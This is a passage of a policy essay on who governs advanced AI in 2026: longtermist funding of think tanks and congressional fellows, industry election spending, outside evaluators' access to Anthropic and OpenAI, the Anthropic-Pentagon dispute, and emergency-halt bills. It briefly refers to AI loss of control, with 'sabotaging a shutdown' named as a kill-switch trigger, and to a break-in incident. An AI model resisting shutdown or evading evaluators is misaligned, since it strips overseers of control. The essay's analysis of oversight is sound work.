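| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | $2.9 million | First group of fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million, from Good Ventures | Support for the institute |

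These grants total $127 million, about three-quarters of which went to CSET, a think tank on technology and security that depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding. The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI in spring 2023.

Some of the same people have worked at several of these institutions. Jason Matheny founded CSET, oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and then became head of RAND, where he could spend both 2023 grants at his discretion. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, circulated a plan to require licences for advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional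 staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the document was not final and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

RAND's denial is easy to believe, because the foundation had no need to change anyone's mind. Matheny was already a prominent effective altruist when the money arrived. Donors generally look for people who agree with them and fund their work, which is legal and ordinary. But a legislator who hears the same warning from RAND, CSET and a staff member may think that three institutions reached it independently.

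Critics also feared that the network would use up Congress's attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, told Politico that Congress tends to give a technology one burst of attention and then move on. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected speculative dangers to draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. RAND replied that analysts can study both. Later events fit RAND's view better. In 2025 Congress outlawed the publication of sexual deepfakes, a harm that AI was already causing, but had still not acted on licensing.

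### Fellows in Congress

Horizon temporarily places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries, which a 1970 American law allows nonprofits to do. In 2023 its fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators the majority leader relied on most for AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Others worked in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones, and reported that many fellows are offered full-time government jobs afterwards.

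Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He thinks fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, and Open Philanthropy had a position on AI and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more to the layers between donor and fellow. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy advisers through a seemingly independent foundation, and asked for full disclosure.

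Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the institute promotes no policies, does not ask applicants what they believe about long-term risk and does not steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing them. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, the foundation said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

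Some evidence suggests that the fellows think for themselves. A few have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation, and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, has hosted fellows. But a donor who wants sympathetic staff may not need to screen anyone, because people who worry about AI are more likely to apply.

The Washington Examiner's main example of influence was export controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to write it. Many effective altruists support limits on chip sales to China, but so do national security hawks, and Banks might well have introduced the same bill without any help. A better test would compare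 the bills and votes of offices that took fellows with those of similar offices that applied for a fellow but did not get one.

Zwetsloot's other defence, that Congress badly lacks technical staff and would otherwise depend on company lobbyists, is true. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for fellows. The shortage explains why senators accept the help, but a fund that Congress controlled could meet the same need without letting a foundation decide which subjects get extra staff. A senator can ignore or dismiss a fellow, and voters can vote the senator out, so the current arrangement passes the test of accountability better than a company's board does, although voters may never learn who paid for the fellow.

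### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have far more to spend on politics than longtermist organisations do, and charities such as Coefficient Giving cannot legally support candidates. Leading the Future, the largest political committee focused on AI in the 2026 campaign, said it had raised $125 million during 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes state laws on AI in favour of lighter national rules. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million, mostly on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

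On these figures, which exclude later donations, the companies that wanted lighter rules had $190 million and Anthropic had $20 million. Leading the Future raised about as much in one year as CSET, RAND and Horizon received from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations in the five years covered by the table. Think tank grants can shape what officials believe for a decade, but campaign committees can put more immediate pressure on politicians by making them fear losing their seats.

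Anthropic also funds election spending indirectly. The Stanford Review reports that the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a committee that spends on elections, gets most of its funds from Public First, which gets most of its funds from Anthropic. Anthropic publicly announced its gift to Public First, but a voter who sees only the committee's name would not guess that an AI company helped fund it. The same newspaper lists Anthropic as the largest contributor to Representative Jay Obernolte and the second-largest to Representative Ted Lieu, both of whom introduced AI bills in July. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such lists usually combine gifts from employees and from committees that employees fund.

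Critics of effective altruism count Anthropic's $20 million as the movement's money, but Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, regards it as ordinary corporate self-interest, since strict rules could hurt the makers of free, open models that compete with Anthropic's. Raji made a similar point about licensing in 2023, predicting that only a few companies could comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms. That depends on how legislators write the rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

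### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators get closer to AI companies than congressional fellows do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised a team of outsiders "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. No statute specifies what evaluators may see, so each company negotiated its own terms.

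Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first, on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

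Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the bottom tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without it. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the bottom tier. METR's freedom to publish was therefore a concession to one evaluator. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted considerable control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets.

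OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The detailed terms vary, but the assessors write their own reports, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
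| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Narrow; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None on findings about risks, incidents and practices | Staff's remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

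Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The most serious limit is that Transluce cannot report publicly on internal models, since a company's strongest systems are often unreleased. But Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can block a release. If the committee did nothing, the public would have no way of knowing which findings it had ignored.

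Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI makes it difficult for employees to speak freely. Its assessors can talk at length only to people OpenAI has approved, and they must involve the company first if anyone else approaches them. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to want the company to approve the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

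METR's work at OpenAI will also be narrower than METR wanted, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found in a footnote to the announcement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

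Under these agreements, the companies have accepted scrutiny but kept all their power to decide, so an evaluator cannot stop anything they do. A bad report has an effect only if it alarms customers, investors or Congress.

### Is METR too close to the companies?

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano ran, and became independent in 2023. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that one researcher, Joe Benton, had just arrived from Anthropic. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all have strong links with effective altruism. Bak-Coleman also found that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, which links two of OpenAI's four assessors.

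METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges quotes this disclosure and applies the standard for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. By that standard, some of METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Townhall, a conservative site, used the same facts to accuse Amodei of picking a left-wing circle to watch over him.

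METR denies that it has a disqualifying conflict, mainly on the grounds that it accepts no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees. This rule is a real constraint on an organisation that needs expensive specialists, but METR can afford it. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it raised $71 million from donors in six months. METR also sought stronger terms the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about every limit on access.

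The rule about money does not cover free use of the companies' models or permission to come back, which METR can get only from the companies. Bak-Coleman argues that no code of conduct can remove the pressure this creates. The association of evaluators to which METR belongs has written such a code, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors need not disclose their own stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at his sister's company, at four times his salary, while he is assessing it. In a milder, real case, Anthropic offered a job to a METR researcher during the acceleration study. The researcher turned it down, and METR told readers about the offer.

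Some closeness between evaluators and AI companies is hard to avoid, because few people can judge the safety of a leading AI model without having worked on one, and most of those who have are friends or former colleagues. Financial auditing has the same difficulty. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States stopped relying on auditors to police themselves and set up a public board to inspect them. A government could similarly choose the AI evaluators, pay them and guarantee their access, so that companies could not reward a lenient report by inviting the evaluator back.

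Critics suspect METR of two opposing biases. People who share the movement's fears might exaggerate a danger, while people with friends at Anthropic might play it down. Neither bias is clearly evident so far. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before frightened many people and probably appealed to some investors, so it is hard to say whose interest the estimate served.

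A shortage of evaluators may be a more immediate problem than friendship. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a person's. Even completely impartial evaluators would have missed things in so little time.

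### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter asking the government to slow automated AI research, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Its signatories came from all the leading American AI companies. The Stanford Review treats it as an early step in a campaign that effective altruists had planned. On this account, METR and Redwood supplied technical support on 26 August, Jacob Coxon's resignation drew in the public two weeks later, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the government and the companies to limit the pace of development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

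The strongest evidence of planning concerns Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his statement from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Three people shared it within 15 minutes, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel. Wilcox adds that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon. So somebody organised the publicity, and some people in the movement probably knew about it beforehand. A planned announcement can still be sincere, and whistleblowers in other industries also organise publicity because an unknown employee who just posts a complaint will usually be ignored.

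The claim that donors directed the whole summer's campaign needs much more evidence, such as a grant for the letter, a funder's comments on a draft, or messages that set the order of events. The Stanford Review cites none of these. It connects Guidelight to the movement through the past jobs and political donations of Guidelight's leaders, but it names no grant to Guidelight. It names two funders for Encode, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both. Tallinn co-founded the institute, but the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its president. Coefficient Giving appears only as the main funder of a forecasting institute that Guidelight's chief executive advises.

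Even a shared donor would be weak evidence that two AI safety groups secretly coordinate, because the field has so few donors. Suppose four in five groups take money from the same handful of sources. Two groups picked at random would then both be funded by those sources 64% of the time. If groups that secretly coordinate always share donors, finding that two groups share donors raises the odds that they coordinate by a factor of only about 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.64). The four-in-five figure is invented, but the true one is probably high.

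The order of events doesn't fit central direction especially well either. Lieu and Obernolte introduced their bills on 23 July, five days before the letter came out. The break-in that started these events was OpenAI's own failure. Most signatories live on salaries from AI companies rather than grants, and could lose money in a slowdown.

Encode's later behaviour is the best evidence that taking a donor's money need not mean obeying the donor. Encode gets money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and so has a long-standing stake in the company. Yet in October 2026 Calvin publicly attacked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, saying it would override many state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. He also accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise to stop if it could not show that its models were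 safe. Amodei replied at length, listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying the release of Mythos. If Encode and Anthropic were two branches of one directed campaign, they would be unlikely to argue in public over the law it was supposed to produce.

Many of the people who wrote the letter, investigated the break-in and promoted Coxon's warning know each other, read the same forums and want the same thing. They can act together without a conspiracy or anyone giving orders. Trade unions and churches act together openly, and readers can fairly ask the organisers of the next letter to list their funders at the bottom.

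### Two opposite charges of capture

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry or group it is supposed to control. Some critics think the effective altruism movement has captured the government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Williams wrote in November 2026 that AI companies have captured the movement. He thinks it has grown too close to them and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

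To show that the movement had captured the government, critics would need policies that officials adopted only because of the network and that lasted after its allies left office. The network had real influence under President Biden. In October 2023 Matheny told RAND's staff that their analysis had informed new export controls and an executive action that the White House was about to announce. He was boasting to colleagues, but the claim was specific, and Biden signed an executive order on AI that month. Trump revoked the order, the network's main achievement, on his first day back in office, and the network spent 2026 under attack from the White House, so it had access to one administration but did not control the state.

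The accord that the companies signed with the same White House shows how hard it can be to trace influence. Longtermists funded the idea of outside evaluation for years, and an administration that despises them has now endorsed it. They may have persuaded officials indirectly, but it is at least as likely that a summer of AI break-ins did so, when most voters already favoured independent standards.

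Williams's charge would need different evidence, showing that groups dependent on AI wealth treat the companies more leniently than similar groups that are not, or that they lose grants after criticising them. The conditions for this are in place. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) calculated in March that the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders were worth nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference the month before, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. After the share offering, an estimate quoted in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (2026) put the total potential giving by Anthropic and its staff at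 about $156 billion. The pledges are voluntary, and the founders can withdraw them.

A charity that hopes for a share of that money has a reason to be polite about Anthropic, even if nobody at the company asks it to. Researchers who feared offending longtermist funders in 2021 described the same pressure. However, Encode has not been polite, and Transformer published its article although Coefficient Giving is its main funder. These are only two cases, and both groups are funded by older money. CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (2026) reports that Amodei told the New York Times in 2023 that he was "sympathetic" to effective altruism's ideas but did not like dividing people into tribes.

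Wilcox in effect combines the two charges by claiming that Anthropic uses the movement's think tanks, journalists and advocates to get the laws it wants. If he is right, we would expect those groups to support Anthropic when its commercial interests conflict with public safety. The draft bill was such a case, because overriding state laws would have made business easier for every AI company. The movement's best-known advocate on that subject opposed the bill. Critics could test his claim systematically by comparing the positions that groups with and without Anthropic-linked money take on the same bill.

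The test will be more informative in a few years, because most of the Anthropic money has not reached any charity yet. Someone could record now what each AI safety group says about Anthropic, then check whether the groups that receive large gifts from its founders change their tone more than the rest.

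## The rival claims of governments and citizens

The weaknesses of longtermist organisations do not give anyone else a right to govern AI. Governments and citizens' bodies must pass the same five tests of consent, accountability, competence, freedom from conflicts of interest, and reversibility. An elected government starts with a much stronger claim to consent than a longtermist organisation. The American government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use Claude made it clearer how well that government meets the other four tests.

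### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). Two months later the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court petition that it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reports that the government rejected any restrictions, even though the Pentagon had said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

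The talks collapsed on the eve of the war between the United States and Iran. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had traditionally reserved for foreign adversaries. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which called the government's written justification "slim".

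Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it, as Huamani (2026) reported. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation made under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

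Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about retaliation. The Washington majority rejected the retaliation claim and held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons. A supplier that controls how its software operates can therefore count as a risk even if it is loyal. Anthropic objects that this could cover every government contractor, and most software companies do control how their products work. The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that would have let Anthropic respond first, reasoning that a response would not have changed the secretary's mind. That is a weak excuse, because hearing the other side matters most when officials have already made up their minds.

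Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation, which stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, was still in force at the time.

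### Deciding and declining

The government's side rests on the sound democratic principle that voters should choose the people who decide how the country fights. Voters did not elect Dario Amodei or any other AI executive. If one supplier can rule out surveillance, another can rule out helping a particular ally, and the country's defence policy would depend on its contractors' opinions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) adds the practical worry that commanders cannot plan properly if a company whose AI they depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

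Amodei accepts that the military must make operational decisions. He says the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, and that present AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons. His side can also appeal to the sound principle that a free country does not normally force people to supply things they think wrong. When drug companies refused to sell their products for executions, states had to look elsewhere. Similarly, Anthropic was not trying to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with somebody else's software.

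These principles conflict much less than the two sides suggest. The Pentagon could have respected both by ending the contract and buying from a competitor. Its best argument for doing more is that Claude was already in use, and a supplier that can alter or restrict a product after the sale has more power than one that only refuses to sell. Agreeing on the limits in advance would have dealt with most of that problem without banning contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

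The dispute also shows why an elected government needs checks as much as a private trust does. Anthropic had publicly criticised the officials who judged it a danger, so they had a conflict of interest. Their decision was expensive for the company, even though it could be legally reversed. In April the appeals court described what was at stake for Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. It still went on to hold the largest share offering in history, but a smaller supplier might have given in or gone bankrupt.

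Congress could settle both disputed limits with a law that applies to all suppliers. Elected representatives would then make the decision, and it would not change whenever the Pentagon changed contractors. Amodei has asked for rules that cover every leading American AI company, though his request concerns AI safety more than the use of AI in war.

### The campaign of September 2026

In mid-September, after Amodei and other company heads had called for a slower pace, the administration criticised effective altruism, the movement it blamed for the alarm. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". Forlini reports that Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, and that Emil Michael,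 who runs research at the Pentagon, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". According to Austin, Trump also threatened companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down.

Hardly any of this addressed whether people might lose control of AI. Trump came closest when he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He evidently meant to make readers suspicious, but people usually find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Critics who say Anthropic wants strict rules to crush its competitors at least describe a motive, but they have to assume the rules would help Anthropic, which is the opposite of what Trump said.

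The administration argued that a slowdown might let China take the lead, which is a serious objection, but someone could accept it and still think the danger is real. Sankar's comparison with a Leninist vanguard was also a fair challenge about who should decide. But calling the danger a "hoax" is a factual claim, and the officials quoted in these reports offered no evidence for it. Discrediting effective altruists would not have answered the many Americans who share their fear but have never heard of the movement.

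The administration did not treat the danger as a hoax in its policy. In June Trump had signed an order that lets the government assess the security risks of the most advanced models before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. On 29 September, about two weeks after the "hoax" post, he hosted the AI companies' leaders as they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

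Austin criticises how that accord came about. It is voluntary and, by its own terms, "morally binding". It allows the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, which they had feared would break competition law. The morning after the signing, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and had attended, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with the companies. The administration can therefore approve cooperation it likes and prosecute cooperation it dislikes, such as a joint slowdown.

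Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the political philosopher Philip Pettit considers people unfree if someone has an unchecked ability to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A company that has to guess which safety agreements will annoy the president is unfree in this sense, and so is the public, which has no part in the guessing. Winning an election gives a president authority to carry out the law, but Congress had passed no law specifying what these companies could agree to.

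### Who could order a halt

Several members of Congress want to replace this improvisation with legislation. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered subjects from teacher training to the largest models, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits. Those that didn't comply would have faced fines and court injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In exchange, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models.

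The sponsors divided most of the draft into 11 smaller bills, which a House committee approved in July. They reworked the draft's safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Both bills would give the government power to stop an AI system in an emergency. The details below come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

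| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that a model contributes to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Loss of control, such as sabotaging a shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
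| Main limits | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; renewing a final order takes a fresh finding | The response must be proportionate to the incident |
| Appeal | A hearing at which the government must justify the order, then the courts | Reconsideration, then an appeals court; the order stays in force during reconsideration |
| Highest civil fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

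Under either bill, a member of the president's cabinet would decide, and no foundation, evaluator or company trust could stop another company's model. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a much stronger position than they have now. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have only the access that those companies agreed to. Under the Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

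This is close to the arrangement that Viehoff's theory allows, in which a legislature sets the acceptable level of risk and experts judge whether a model exceeds it. But the bill doesn't quite set the level. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier would have to weigh possible cures against possible deaths. Two careful people can reach opposite answers to that calculation, as the example with invented numbers showed. Congress could avoid handing the choice to a private body by fixing a limit itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster of a given size, although nobody could measure that probability very well.

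Developers would also choose their own verifiers, as companies choose their financial auditors. A verifier would have to certify that it had no conflict of interest, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the market was independent of the industry. These precautions are useful, but a company could still prefer the verifier that seemed least likely to cause trouble.

The Kill Switch Act has a different gap. It covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A powerful model that a company used only for its own research would apparently not be covered, although *AI 2027* and similar scenarios place the main danger there. Anadolu Agency also points out that the bill generally applies outside structured tests, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal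 use. Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both, because the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the only federal power to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe.

The events of 2026 make the drawback of giving the power to the cabinet obvious. Secretaries who share Trump's view of the risk might never use it, and those who resent a particular company might use it too readily. The FRONTIER Act protects better against abuse, since its orders expire and the government has to justify them. Neither bill does much about a government that refuses to act.

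### Where the bills stand

Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and by early December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would leave stricter state laws in place and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to approve powers to shut down AI systems before the new members arrived in January, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

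Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Laws on AI safety will therefore probably need either the president's agreement or a good deal of Republican support.

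Others in Congress would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Under the ban, Congress itself would order the halt, without an official first having to find an emergency. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. Her plan would also let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns and require the largest companies to get Congress's approval to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

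Organisations with longtermist roots have mostly asked for public power of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI began as the Legal Priorities Project, a longtermist research group. Bullock (2026), a researcher there, judged in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act draft was the best federal proposal so far on advanced AI but harmful overall, because it would override too many state laws. After the sponsors narrowed that part, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Encode AI's Nathan Calvin also welcomed the bill, with reservations.

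These groups can still use their influence badly when they lobby for public authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the election committee that Anthropic funds, ran advertisements against Trahan over the June draft. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that the advertisements ignored the safety rules and linked the override of state laws to school shootings. Leicht, who says he liked the draft, concedes that opposing it was a reasonable bet on getting a better deal later, but fears that such attacks will teach other politicians to avoid the subject. If the advertisements were as misleading as he describes, the group was asking for a democratic decision while making it harder for voters to reach an informed one.

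### Slow, ignorant or captured

Longtermists who distrust governments usually object first that they act too slowly. Even Obernolte called the progress of his own bills "a frustratingly slow process", and by mid-September none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Illinois has passed the first state law to require yearly outside audits of the largest developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

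Once a statute exists, however, a secretary could issue an emergency order within days. States can also act while Congress debates. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed a three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Industry groups answer that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most. One group claims that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

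Governments may also lack the people to judge an advanced model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists, notes that the bill sets up its main regulator in a single line of its definitions and then gives it a long list of rules to write. Trahan's revisions would create a proper Office of AI Security. Britain has shown that a government can hire for this work, since its AI Security Institute produced some of the best evidence about Mythos 5. But the institute also left the internet connected in its own test, so public experts need supervision as much as private ones.

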